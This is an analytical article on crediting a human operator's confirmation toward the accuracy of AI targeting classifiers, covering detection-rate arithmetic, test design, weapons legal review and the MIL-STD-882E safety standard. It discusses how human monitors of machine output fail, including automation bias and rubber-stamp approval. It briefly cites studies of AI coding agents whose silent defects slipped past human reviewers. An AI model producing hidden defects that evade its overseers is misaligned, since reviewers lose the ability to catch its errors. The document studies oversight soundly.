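# Counting an operator's confirmation toward a weapon's accuracy

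## What it means to give credit for a human check

Some weapons and targeting systems rely on a classifier, software that sorts people or objects into targets and non-targets, to find what a force might attack. Each time the classifier proposes a particular person or object as a target, the proposal is called a nomination. A person then approves or rejects each nomination, and nobody fires without that approval, which is called operator confirmation. This step can be part of a weapon, as when a missile's seeker picks out a vehicle and waits for a crew member to accept it. It can also be part of a decision-support system, software that informs or proposes a targeting decision that a person formally makes.

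A weapons program may have a requirement that allows 2% of nominations to be wrong, and a classifier that gets 10% wrong in testing. The program can improve the classifier, or it can argue that the shortfall hardly matters because a person approves every engagement and will reject the bad nominations. Authorities who accept this argument give credit for the human check, meaning that they lower their estimate of the risk, or demand less accuracy or testing of the machine, because a person checks its output.

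Engineers call the underlying idea defense in depth, which means relying on several safeguards so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Judging whether it holds for a given weapon requires numbers, and the usual assurances contain none. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes a typical assurance from a Pentagon official, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." A reviewer can learn from this who makes the decision, but not how often that person notices a wrong nomination.

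### Who decides what

A legal reviewer judges whether the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to conduct this weapons review for each new weapon, means or method of warfare. An acquisition authority, the official who approves a program for production or service, decides whether the missed requirement blocks the purchase. A test organization supplies the measurements. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, approves test plans and evaluates performance in a report to Congress and the department's leadership. Its work informs production and fielding decisions, which others make. Finally, the commander decides whether to use the system in a given operation, with how many operators and at what pace.

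After an acquisition authority gives credit for a human check, a commander can change the conditions that justified it. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, writes that an operator's success at spotting errors probably depends on the time available, the selection and training of operators, their working hours, and how far they can understand the software. A commander controls several of these factors. If the authority accepts a weaker classifier because unhurried operators caught its errors in a trial, that acceptance is valid only for unhurried operators.

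Reviewers may also have little time. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a US memorandum of September 28, 2026 on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information, and for interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. A lawyer cannot commission a trial of operators in that time, and will have to assume their performance unless someone has already measured it.

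### False positives and false nominations

A classifier's "error rate" can mean either of two figures. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the classifier labels as targets. The false nomination share is the share of nominations that are wrong, and it depends on how common real targets are as well as on the classifier.

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of non-targets. It scans three areas, each with 10,000 non-targets but a different number of real targets.

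| Real targets present | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | False nomination share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

Every row uses the same classifier, which has a false positive rate of 1%. A program that reports this 1% to a reviewer may have a system that gets one nomination in ten wrong, or nine in ten.

The mix of targets and non-targets in the test set can also hide the problem. On a bench test with 500 of each, the same classifier would produce 450 correct nominations and 5 wrong ones, so 1.1% of its nominations would be false. It would meet the 2% requirement on that test, even though it would fail it in all three areas of the table.

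Even careful work can confuse the false positive rate with the false nomination share. When Wolf compares methods of classification, he uses "rate of false positives" to mean the rate at which a method labels non-targets as targets. His later example is two false positives in every ten potential targets that the system classifies, which is a share of nominations. The confusion doesn't affect his legal argument, which needs only the idea that fewer errors are better, but it would undermine an acceptance decision, because the two figures can differ by a factor of ten or of ninety. The false nomination share is the right figure for confirmation, since the operator sees only nominations.

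### The errors that remain after confirmation

Wolf also uses the term "detection rate" for the operator's part of the calculation, which is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects.

Return to the program in trouble. Of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong and 900 are right, and suppose that the operator approves every right one. With a detection rate d, the operator lets through 100 × (1 − d) wrong nominations, and these go forward with the 900 right ones. Write w for the false nomination share and e for the share of engagements that are wrong after confirmation. Then

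e = w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

The error rate after the operator's check is the number of wrong nominations the operator did not reject, divided by the total number of nominations the operator did not reject.

To keep e at or below 2%, the operator may approve at most 18 of the 100 wrong nominations, since 18 out of 918 is just under 2% and 19 out of 919 is just over. The detection rate must therefore be at least about 82%. A rate of 80% is slightly too low, because rejected nominations drop out of the total and 20 wrong engagements out of 920 is 2.2%. Multiplying 10% by 20% gives 2% because it leaves the rejected nominations in the total. At a detection rate of 30%, the operator approves 70 wrong nominations, and 70 out of 970 engagements, about 7.2%, hit something that is not a target.

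The same equation gives the size of the credit. Solved for w, it shows the worst classifier that a given operator can bring within the limit:

w = e / (1 − d + ed)

Under a 2% limit, an operator who detects 90% of wrong nominations could make up for a classifier that gets 17% of its nominations wrong. An operator who detects 30% could make up for one that gets 2.8% wrong. With the second operator, the human check raises the allowable classifier error rate by less than one percentage point, and a classifier with a 10% error rate would be far from acceptable.

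The required detection rate also depends on how common targets are. In the second area of the table, with 100 real targets, it rises from 82% to about 98% because there are fewer enemies there, even though the weapon and the operator are the same.

The calculation has so far assumed that the operator never rejects a real target, but Wolf notes that a person who applies further checks will inevitably reject some. These rejections also affect the share of engagements that are wrong. An operator who rejects 30% of all nominations without looking at them has the same 30% detection rate as before. But 630 correct nominations and 70 wrong ones go forward, so 10% of engagements are still wrong. There are fewer wrong strikes only because there are fewer strikes overall. A detection rate therefore means little without the share of correct nominations that the operator rejects.

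### What it takes to demonstrate a detection rate

Aerospace engineers face a very similar problem when they rely on human inspectors to find cracks in metal parts. Some inspectors miss cracks, but engineers design the parts on the assumption that inspectors will find nearly all cracks above a certain size. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an explainer from the standards body ASTM, describes the usual qualification test, in which an inspector gets 29 independent opportunities to find a crack of the given size. Finding all 29 demonstrates, at 95% confidence, a detection probability of at least 90%.

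If an inspector's true detection rate were exactly 90%, the chance of 29 catches in a row would be 0.9 to the 29th power, or 4.7%. A worse inspector would have an even smaller chance, so a perfect score rules out, at a 5% cutoff, any rate under 90%. Twenty-eight trials are not quite enough, because the chance is then 5.2%. An inspector who misses one of the 29 may take 17 more trials, and catching all of those, for 45 out of 46, supports the same claim.

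If an operator catches the false nomination in each of 29 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the operator misses fewer than 10% of false nominations. Showing the 82% catch rate in the worked example at the same confidence would take 16 catches in 16 trials, and the 98% needed in the sparser area would take about 160 catches without a miss.

These are small numbers by the standards of weapons testing, but they are harder to reach than they look. Only false nominations count as trials. If one nomination in ten is wrong, 29 false ones arrive mixed in with some 260 correct ones, and the testers must know which is which. A good operator can also fail, because someone with a true detection rate of 95% has only about a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. A fair test therefore needs more trials and has to allow some misses.

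The trials must be independent, and 29 images of the same convoy are much closer to one trial than to 29. ASTM adds that all the trials must represent the same type and size of defect, because inspectors find some defects more easily than others. If a classifier mistakes farm machinery for launchers and civilians with tools for fighters, an operator may be excellent at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other. A figure pooled across both kinds would then apply only to the mix of errors in the test.

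Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) explain in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* that NASA's standard for metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crew applies the 90% requirement to the method together with the specific inspector, so one expert's demonstration does not qualify their colleagues. The standard also requires testers to establish how often the inspector reports a flaw in sound metal. The guidebook points out that someone who calls every part flawed achieves 100% detection, just as an operator who rejects everything would catch every error.

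The analogy with crack inspection has limits. Unlike a crack, an enemy may well try to avoid detection by looking like a civilian, and the mix of errors can shift as both sides adapt. A crack inspector's test piece also resembles the real part more closely than a test range resembles a war. Both differences are reasons to run more than 29 trials and to repeat them. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, calls for verification and realistic testing that give "sufficient confidence" in such systems. The inspectors' rule at least shows how many trials a stated level of confidence requires.

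### The case for credit and the conditions it rests on

There is a good argument for counting the operator's confirmation. An operator who can only approve or reject cannot add a wrong engagement to the classifier's list, so every false nomination they catch is a gain, and two imperfect checks can outperform one. In the worked example, one in ten of the classifier's nominations is wrong, which fails the requirement. The operator is unexceptional, missing 18 errors in 100, but together they meet the limit.

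Insisting on a classifier that makes fewer wrong nominations can also mean missing more real targets. Wolf describes a system that nominates only people who match its full profile. One in 100 of its nominations is wrong, but it misses half the real targets. Loosening the match finds many of those targets but also nominates more civilians. If an operator can reliably remove the civilians, a force can use the looser setting to find more targets and still keep errors low. Wolf therefore considers the classifier's errors together with the operator's detection rate when he asks whether a method can distinguish well enough to be lawful.

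However, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report the criticism that oversight may serve merely to legitimize imperfect AI systems. The critics are right if, for example, a program could have built a classifier with 2% of its nominations wrong, but accepts 10% because an operator will check them, and the operator detects only 30% of the errors. Then 7.2% of engagements are wrong, more than three times the rate the better classifier would have produced with no human check. Adding an operator reduces harm if the classifier stays the same, but giving credit for the operator lets the program accept a worse classifier, and the outcome then depends on whether the detection rate is as high as the program claimed.

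The case for crediting the operator's check depends on three conditions: the authorities know the rate at which operators catch errors, the testers measured that rate on the errors this classifier makes, and the program counts it only once.

The evidence on whether people catch machine errors is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, and others in which people relied too heavily on the output or overrode output that was correct. Nobody can infer the detection rate for a given crew and display from general experience, so it has to be measured. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the areas where testing will be critical. But the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that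 its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature," so a program that claims a detection rate today should expect questions about how it obtained that rate.

An operator's rejection rate can be worse than no rate at all if it is measured on the wrong errors. The classifier's false nominations are the non-targets that look most like targets to it, and they will often fool a person looking at the same picture. An operator who rejects 95% of random non-targets from an archive may therefore reject fewer of these. The degree to which one safeguard's failure makes another's more likely is called dependence. Measuring the operator on the classifier's own errors accounts for dependence, because the rate then includes the cases that fool both. The operator's information also matters. Wolf distinguishes an operator who reviews the classifier's data and asks whether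 the nomination seems right from one who applies information the classifier did not use. New information gives the operator a chance to catch errors that look convincing in the classifier's data.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less independent scrutiny than it needs, makes matters worse, and people may not notice it in themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even as they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of a defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to help people review such agents. It helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had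 no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Reviewing code is very different from reviewing targets, and neither study shows how often a weapon's operators would catch its errors. The studies do give reason to distrust estimates of that rate based on operators' confidence or their success with errors that are easy to see.

Programs can easily double count a human check, either by crediting it more than once or by adding it to a figure that already includes it. Some test results include the person's contribution without being labeled that way. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) points out that the rating scales test pilots use evaluate the human-machine team, so the pilot's skill and alertness influence the score. Suppose a targeting program runs a field trial in which operators confirm every nomination, and 70 of the 970 engagements, or 7.2%, are wrong. An analyst takes 7.2% as the classifier's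 own error rate, assumes operators will catch 82% of those errors, and reports that about 1.4% of the remaining engagements will be wrong, which appears to meet the system's 2% limit. But the operators had already checked every nomination in the trial, and the 70 errors are the ones they missed.

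## Legal reviews of weapons that depend on an operator

An analyst who counts the operator twice may give a lawyer an error rate of 1.4% when the real one is 7.2%. Whether this changes the legal answer depends on the rule, because some rules set a minimum that every weapon must meet and others require only what is feasible.

### What a reviewer has to determine

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances." Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a weapon that would break the law in all circumstances must not be fielded, while one that would break it in some circumstances needs restrictions on its use. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider possible misuse. This is relevant to whether an operator's confirmation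 counts toward the weapon's accuracy, because a program that plans to have a person approve every engagement will present that approval as part of the expected use.

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States, which is not a party, says that Article 36 does not reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

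The US policy is also narrower than Article 36, since it covers weapons and weapon systems but not other means and methods of warfare. A missile's seeker is an integral part of the missile, so a reviewer would examine it under either. The two may differ on software that sends target nominations to a headquarters. Buchan considers such software a means of warfare if it informs targeting, even though people make the final decisions, and Article 36 then requires a review. The US policy might not require one unless officials treat the software as part of a weapon system.

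Article 36 sets no standard of accuracy, so the reviewer has to take one from other rules, chiefly three in the same Protocol. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and military objectives. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one to take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective.

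A state cannot excuse an indiscriminate attack by pointing to its military value, but the word "feasible" in Article 57 leaves room for judgment. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if the civilian harm it prevents outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that the states drafting the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly. A force can therefore hit the wrong target without violating Article 57, as long as it did everything feasible to verify the target.

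None of these rules sets a numerical error rate. The 2% limit in the worked example came from the program's own requirement. States instead describe in words how sure an attacker must be, and Sari collects their formulas. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain expect reasonable certainty. The United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief. Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misconceived, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk posed by a mistake.

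Norway's formula is the easiest to turn into a percentage. In the area with 100 real targets and 10,000 non-targets, 47% of nominations were right, so a nomination alone would fall short. An operator who rejects 30% of the wrong nominations and none of the right ones raises the figure to 56%. The average approved target would then pass, but 44% of engagements would be wrong. That doesn't mean the manual permits such a weapon. Its formula is for a soldier deciding about one target, given everything known about it, while a reviewer has to judge a weapon that will engage many.

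### How Wolf combines the classifier and the operator

Wolf sets out a sequence for judging the classifier and the operator together. He writes about forces that use decision-support systems, not about weapons reviews, but a reviewer assessing a weapon's expected use faces the same questions.

The force first measures how many false positives the classifier produces. Wolf counts this measurement as itself a precaution, because the later decisions depend on it. The force then takes the operator's detection rate into account and asks whether the classifier and operator together distinguish well enough to meet the law's minimum standard. If the classifier produces an extremely high number of false positives and the operator does not correct them, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

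A method that passes may still need improvement. Wolf imagines a change to the classifier that would halve its false positives but delay its use and take more computing time. The law may require the change if two in ten proposed targets are wrong, because halving the errors would spare many civilians. If one in 100 is wrong, the benefit is much smaller and may not justify the same delay.

Military cost enters only at this last stage. In a footnote, Wolf says that a state may decline a precaution as too costly only if the attack would meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality without it. (Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.)

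The operator's detection rate therefore affects both whether the method meets the legal minimum and whether a better classifier is worth its cost. Suppose 200 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and an improvement would cut this to 100. If operators detect 82% of errors, the improvement prevents 18 wrong engagements, because operators would have caught the other 82. If they detect only 30%, it prevents 70. If a program claims 82% when the real rate is 30%, the improvement looks about a quarter as valuable as it is, and a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the law does not require it.

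Wolf also argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, from choosing the classifier's features to locating the target. In his example, a force carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then wastes that work by ordering its pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian buildings. By the same reasoning, a program cannot skip a feasible improvement to its classifier just because an operator will look at the nominations later. The operator's presence may make the improvement less valuable, but the program still has to consider it.

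### Two ways an operator can catch an error

In what Wolf calls a plausibility test, the operator judges from the classifier's own data whether a nomination seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the machine's whole analysis, which may combine many weak indicators, in the time that military operations usually allow. The operator can instead check a feature that the machine has not used, for example by watching live video when the classifier worked from phone records.

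A check that uses a new feature generally deserves more credit than one that reviews the same records the classifier used, though Wolf does not rank the two. If a farmer's calls and travel happen to resemble a fighter's, a person reading those records can misidentify him as easily as the classifier did. Video of him plowing a field gives the operator a separate reason to doubt the nomination.

New information helps only if it separates wrong nominations from right ones. Wolf gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system. According to press reports, it nominated suspected militants in Gaza, and its operators checked only that the person was male. Such a check can catch a woman nominated by mistake, but not a civilian man. Wolf adds that operators can misjudge the new feature, especially if it is hard to see or they are tired.

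These two limits multiply. Suppose a classifier wrongly nominates 100 trucks as rocket launchers, and a second camera could show that 80 of them have no launch rails. If operators notice the missing rails 90% of the time, they catch 72 of the 100 errors. This is below the 82% required in the worked example, so about 3% of engagements would be wrong. More training alone could not raise the rate to 82%, because even a perfect observer would catch only the 80 trucks that the camera can show have no rails.

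A reviewer can still count a plausibility test toward a weapon's accuracy if a trial shows that the test works. An experienced analyst may know that brothers in one family share a phone, or that a particular source often gets addresses wrong. If testers have measured how often operators catch the classifier's own errors, the reviewer can use that rate and need not prefer either method. The difference between the methods matters more when nobody has measured the rate, or when field conditions will differ from the trial.

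### Human control as a condition of approval

Buchan gives four reasons why reviewers may find the technical evidence about AI unconvincing. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly due to luck. Incomplete or biased training data can make a system unpredictable in unfamiliar surroundings. A system that continues to learn may behave differently after its tests. An enemy can also hack or deceive a system, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

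Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout its deployment. If these measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that nobody can use the weapon lawfully, in which case it cannot be deployed.

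Buchan does not say whether direct human control would reduce errors, but his examples suggest that it would in some cases. A person may still recognize a school bus after an alteration that deceives the classifier. An operator may also recognize a wedding or a flood that the training data did not cover. Learning after deployment is a harder problem, because the system may begin to make errors that operators never saw in their trial, and the detection rate from that trial would no longer apply. Operators also cannot explain the neural network any better than its developers can.

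An operator can also meet a requirement for human control without reducing errors at all. If the reviewer asks only that a person approve each engagement, approving everything is enough. The requirement then does little more than settle who is responsible for a wrong strike. This has some value, because investigators know whose decision to examine, and people who expect to answer for mistakes may be more careful. But greater care reduces wrong strikes only if it raises the detection rate.

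The same concern has come up in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Sari reports an objection that, under one proposed definition, a weapon could stop counting as autonomous because a person rubber-stamps the targets it selects. He considers the objection valid. Adding that person would change how diplomats classify the weapon but not its error rate.

Another of Buchan's examples suggests a better kind of condition. He imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tests show can tell combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the circumstances in which it is accurate. A condition about operators could similarly state how many nominations each operator may handle in an hour and what information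 they must have, based on the detection rate that operators achieved under those limits.

### Which parts of verification an operator can perform

To write such a condition, the reviewer needs to know what the operator is supposed to check. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four elements:

- gathering information about the target
- assessing how reliable the information is
- deciding whether the target is lawful, which he calls legal characterization
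- confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that all of this concerns, which he calls individuation

He developed this division for weapons that select targets without an operator. But he derived it from a duty that applies to every attack, so it can also be used to test what a confirming operator does.

Many operators would gather little information themselves, because they see only what the system sends them unless they can point another sensor at the target or ask someone on the ground. Sari notes that Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. An operator who sees only the video that the classifier used adds no new type of intelligence.

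Assessing reliability is more realistic if the display shows the source and age of the information. A confidence score alone is not enough, because it is the machine's own estimate of its output. NATO procedure includes a separate quality check on the intelligence behind a planned target before anyone validates the target. An operator with a few seconds for each nomination cannot repeat that check, but may notice that a photograph is a week old.

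Commanders and lawyers can decide much of the legal characterization in advance, for example that enemy air-defense radars are lawful targets. The operator can still help when a general decision does not fit a particular case. A classifier may correctly recognize an enemy soldier but miss that he is wounded or surrendering and therefore legally protected. An operator with a clear view may notice. Testers should check how they scored such cases, because if they counted every enemy soldier as a target, the classifier's error rate would not include attacks on soldiers like this one.

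Operators can be well placed to perform individuation if they give their approval at the right time. Sari points out that someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a particular object is a launcher or a lorry. An operator watching the object just before the weapon strikes can check, but one who approves an entry on a target list in the morning cannot know what the weapon will hit that afternoon. According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian manuals say that forces must keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it has been placed on an approved list.

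An operator's approval can involve several checks or almost none. The reviewer should compare what the operator can check with the reasons the classifier makes mistakes. If the classifier confuses lorries with launchers, an operator with a live view from a better angle may catch many of these mistakes. But the operator cannot tell from a clear picture of the right person that he left an armed group a year ago, so a live view will not help when the classifier relies on outdated intelligence about who belongs to the group.

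Sari does not think the law requires human involvement in every case. He reads Article 57 as requiring people to take part, other things being equal, where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can. But he would allow a sufficiently capable machine to perform all four elements if human involvement would slow an attack until its military advantage disappeared. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, and maintains that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, however accurate the machine is. That may be a good reason to have an operator, but it is not evidence of how many errors the operator will catch.

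### What national guidance says about operators

Australia published a guide to weapons reviews in 2024. Buchan quotes a passage that allows a reviewer to find a weapon generally lawful, subject to "employment considerations." Under another passage, the review of autonomous weapons runs from inception through acquisition and into service. Neither passage sets a minimum detection rate or explains how to measure detection rates. A reviewer could include operators' performance in the employment considerations, but would have to choose the standard.

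Review during service is important because crews can change faster than equipment. Experienced operators leave, training gets shorter, and commanders ask for more targets per day. Buchan rejects continuous review, but he would require a new review if the state's obligations under international law changed or if the weapon changed materially. He would review defensive cyber software again if programmers modified it to pursue an enemy on the enemy's own networks, but not a drone that engineers had made lighter to save fuel.

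The idea of a material change applies less clearly to operators. A commander who halves the time for each nomination changes no hardware or software, but if the detection rate falls from 82% to 64% as a result, the number of wrong engagements doubles. If the original approval relied on the slower pace, the reviewer should treat the faster pace as a material change. British guidance calls for further review after any change in a system's "use or capability," which seems broad enough to cover a change of pace.

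Manuals on targeting cover the operator's task in more detail. Sari reports that the US manual's list of feasible precautions begins with a review of the accuracy and reliability of the information about a target. Under the same manual, being a male of military age is not enough on its own to justify an attack. France's manual calls for positive identification when analysts study the target and again before any engagement. New Zealand's directs commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their information is, and how dangerous it would be to gather more. These provisions help an operator decide what to check, but they do not require a force to measure how often its operators judge correctly.

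### Whether approval can cure an unreliable classifier

Suppose a classifier gets so many nominations wrong that nobody would defend using it alone. One view is that a good operator can still make the weapon lawful, because a weapon's reliability always depends on who uses it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, defends this account of reliability. A rifle may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a forest, but a trained marine will clear the sand and get better results. The article therefore recommends asking whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user. If this is right, a reviewer should assess the weapon together with its operator, because nobody plans to use it without one.

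Ordinary weapons support this view. An artillery shell has no means of distinguishing a barracks from a school, yet artillery can be lawful because gunners can direct it at a specific military objective. If every weapon had to distinguish between targets by itself, most guns would fail legal review.

However, this argument supports only limited credit for an operator's confirmation. If reliability depends on the user, one crew's results may not apply to another, so the program has to show how its actual operators perform. Good use can also require a different skill from catching errors. The article discusses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio emissions and generally cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. It blames negligent users if a force fires such a missile where both are present. The users' skill lies in keeping the missile away from such places, which is little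 evidence that an operator could catch a classifier's individual mistakes.

The opposing view is that an operator's approval is a precaution taken during use, so it cannot make up for a weapon's inability to distinguish military objectives from civilians. Article 57 requires commanders to take feasible precautions, which means that some will be skipped when time or staff run short. Article 51(4) concerns whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military objective at all. On this view, a reviewer should not clear a weapon because of a check that may be skipped under pressure.

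This is a serious objection to counting approvals that a commander can waive, but it goes too far if it rules out counting any operator's approval. Wolf includes the operator's detection rate when he applies the minimum standard. Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, which Buchan defines as the "structural" use of a weapon, as distinct from battlefield tactics. If the weapon cannot fire without approval, and binding procedures fix the operators' workload and the information they receive, the approval is part of what the reviewer assesses. If a commander may shorten or skip the approval, the reviewer should judge the weapon without it.

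An operator's approval can make up for an unreliable classifier, but only if the operator is very good at catching its errors. In the area where 53% of nominations were wrong, the operator had to detect about 98% of the wrong ones. An operator who performs that well does most of the distinguishing, and the classifier mainly indicates where to look. An operator who only checks quickly whether the classifier's own data look plausible is unlikely to reach that detection rate.

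Relying on the operator in this way also limits the commander. Under Wolf's reading, a state may omit a burdensome precaution only if the attack would meet the minimum standards without it. If the weapon meets them only because of the operator's check, a commander who is short of time must still carry out the check in full or not use the weapon.

The commander needs to know this before an operation begins. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which several participants said that users and their legal advisers must understand the conditions for which a reviewer approved an autonomous weapon, including the command and control arrangements. The operators' workload should be one of those conditions. If half of a crew falls ill, the commander will then know that the remaining operators must handle half as many nominations rather than spend half as long on each.

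## The US system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E

A safety engineer on a US weapons program has a set procedure for crediting an operator, which a legal reviewer lacks. US programs use the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) to find hazards in their equipment, reduce them, and present the remaining risk to an official for acceptance. The standard's tables let a program do less analysis of its software when other safeguards, including people, could keep the software from causing harm.

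### From a hazard to a list of tasks

The safety team starts with a hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident (a "mishap" in the standard), and rates how severe the mishap could be. A mishap that could kill someone is catastrophic, the highest of four severity levels. For most equipment, the team then estimates how likely the mishap is and uses a matrix to combine severity and probability into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

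Software needs a different method, because nobody can look up the failure rate of a new program as they could for a valve. The team instead assigns the software to one of five categories according to how much control it has over dangerous hardware. The category and the severity of the possible harm together give a software criticality index, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. For catastrophic harm, the tables work as follows.

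| Control category | Key words of the definition | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention" | 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | "allowing time for predetermined safe detection and intervention" | 1 | Same as for autonomous software |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | "requiring a control entity to complete the command function" | 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
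| 4. Influential | "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap" | 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | "does not possess command or control authority" | 5 | None |

An index of 4 applies to less severe harm and requires only safety-specific testing. If a program leaves the required work unfinished, the manager must either pay to finish it or seek formal acceptance of the risk. That risk counts as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4.

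None of these tables contains an accuracy requirement. A lower category lets the program examine its software less closely, but it does not permit a particular number of extra errors.

### The same classifier in two categories

Suppose a weapons program has target-recognition software that could kill civilians if it mistakes their truck for a rocket launcher. The potential harm is catastrophic. If the software fires on its own and nobody can intervene, it is autonomous and has a software criticality index of 1. The program must then analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

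The program then changes the system so that the software only informs an operator, who fires the weapon. If the software now counts as influential, its index is 3. The program must still do the in-depth testing, but it no longer has to analyze the design or the code, even though the classifier makes the same mistakes as before.

Read literally, the definition of influential software could be said to fit this software, because the weapon stays idle until the operator fires and the operator can avoid a wrong strike by doing nothing. But the definition covers only "safety-related" information, which the standard limits to marginal or negligible harm. Information that could lead an operator to kill the wrong person is safety-critical. Confusingly, the matrix still has an entry for influential software with catastrophic harm, which is how the program arrived at an index of 3.

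Practitioners have also read the "influential" category narrowly. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper from Navy weapons centers, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude that software providing safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard can at best be classed as redundant fault tolerant, with an index of 2. In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, Smith (2018) takes "influential" to imply that no mishap follows if the software fails.

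An index of 2 is also hard to justify if the operator sees only the classifier's picture and label. For software that informs critical decisions, the redundant category requires "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms," and this operator is not independent of the classifier. The software is then semi-autonomous at best. For catastrophic harm, semi-autonomous software has the same index as autonomous software, so adding this operator does not reduce the analysis the program must do.

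The program would have a better case for an index of 2 if it added safeguards that can fail separately. The operator might have a second camera, friendly vehicles might carry transponders, and the weapon might be blocked from firing near protected sites. The safety team would still need to check that these safeguards address the error in question, since a transponder on a friendly tank would not protect a civilian truck.

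### Why programs want a lower category

Smith recommends that engineers who want a lower category consider adding hardware controls or operator verification. He notes that this may save resources by avoiding complex tasks such as code analysis.

Programs that use machine learning have a further reason to make safety depend less on the software. Engineers can read conventional code and test the conditions behind each decision, but a trained neural network has no comparable readable rules. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore think a program probably could not complete all the index 1 tasks for a machine-learning function with catastrophic potential. Until better techniques exist, they consider reducing the software's importance to safety the most effective way to gain confidence. They recommend that programs document whether a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check the model's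 output.

This advice is sensible if the operator's check works, because a good operator might make the weapon safer and requiring an analysis that nobody can perform would not. But the program still needs evidence to replace the analysis it has dropped. A measured detection rate would help, though the control categories do not require one.

Adding an operator also changes who is responsible for safety. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems notes that systems acting without human control shift this responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A program that adds an operator to get a lower index shifts some of it back to the user, who may have had no say in the decision.

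### The order of preference for controls

The standard also ranks the ways of controlling a hazard, from most to least effective:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as interlocks.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Operator confirmation combines several of these measures. A lock that stops the weapon from firing without approval is an engineered feature, and a display that flags doubtful nominations is a warning device. But the lock ensures only that someone approves. Whether that person notices a wrong nomination depends largely on procedures and training, which are last on the list. For catastrophic hazards, the standard advises against using them as the only control. It also forbids a team to record a hazard as eliminated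 because of training or doctrine, however extensive.

Making the classifier more accurate is a design change, so it ranks above training operators to catch its mistakes. A program whose classifier gets 10% of its nominations wrong should consider improving the classifier first. The standard allows for cost, schedule and performance, so the program may still conclude that it cannot feasibly improve the classifier enough, but it cannot justify leaving the classifier unchanged by saying that a person will check the nominations.

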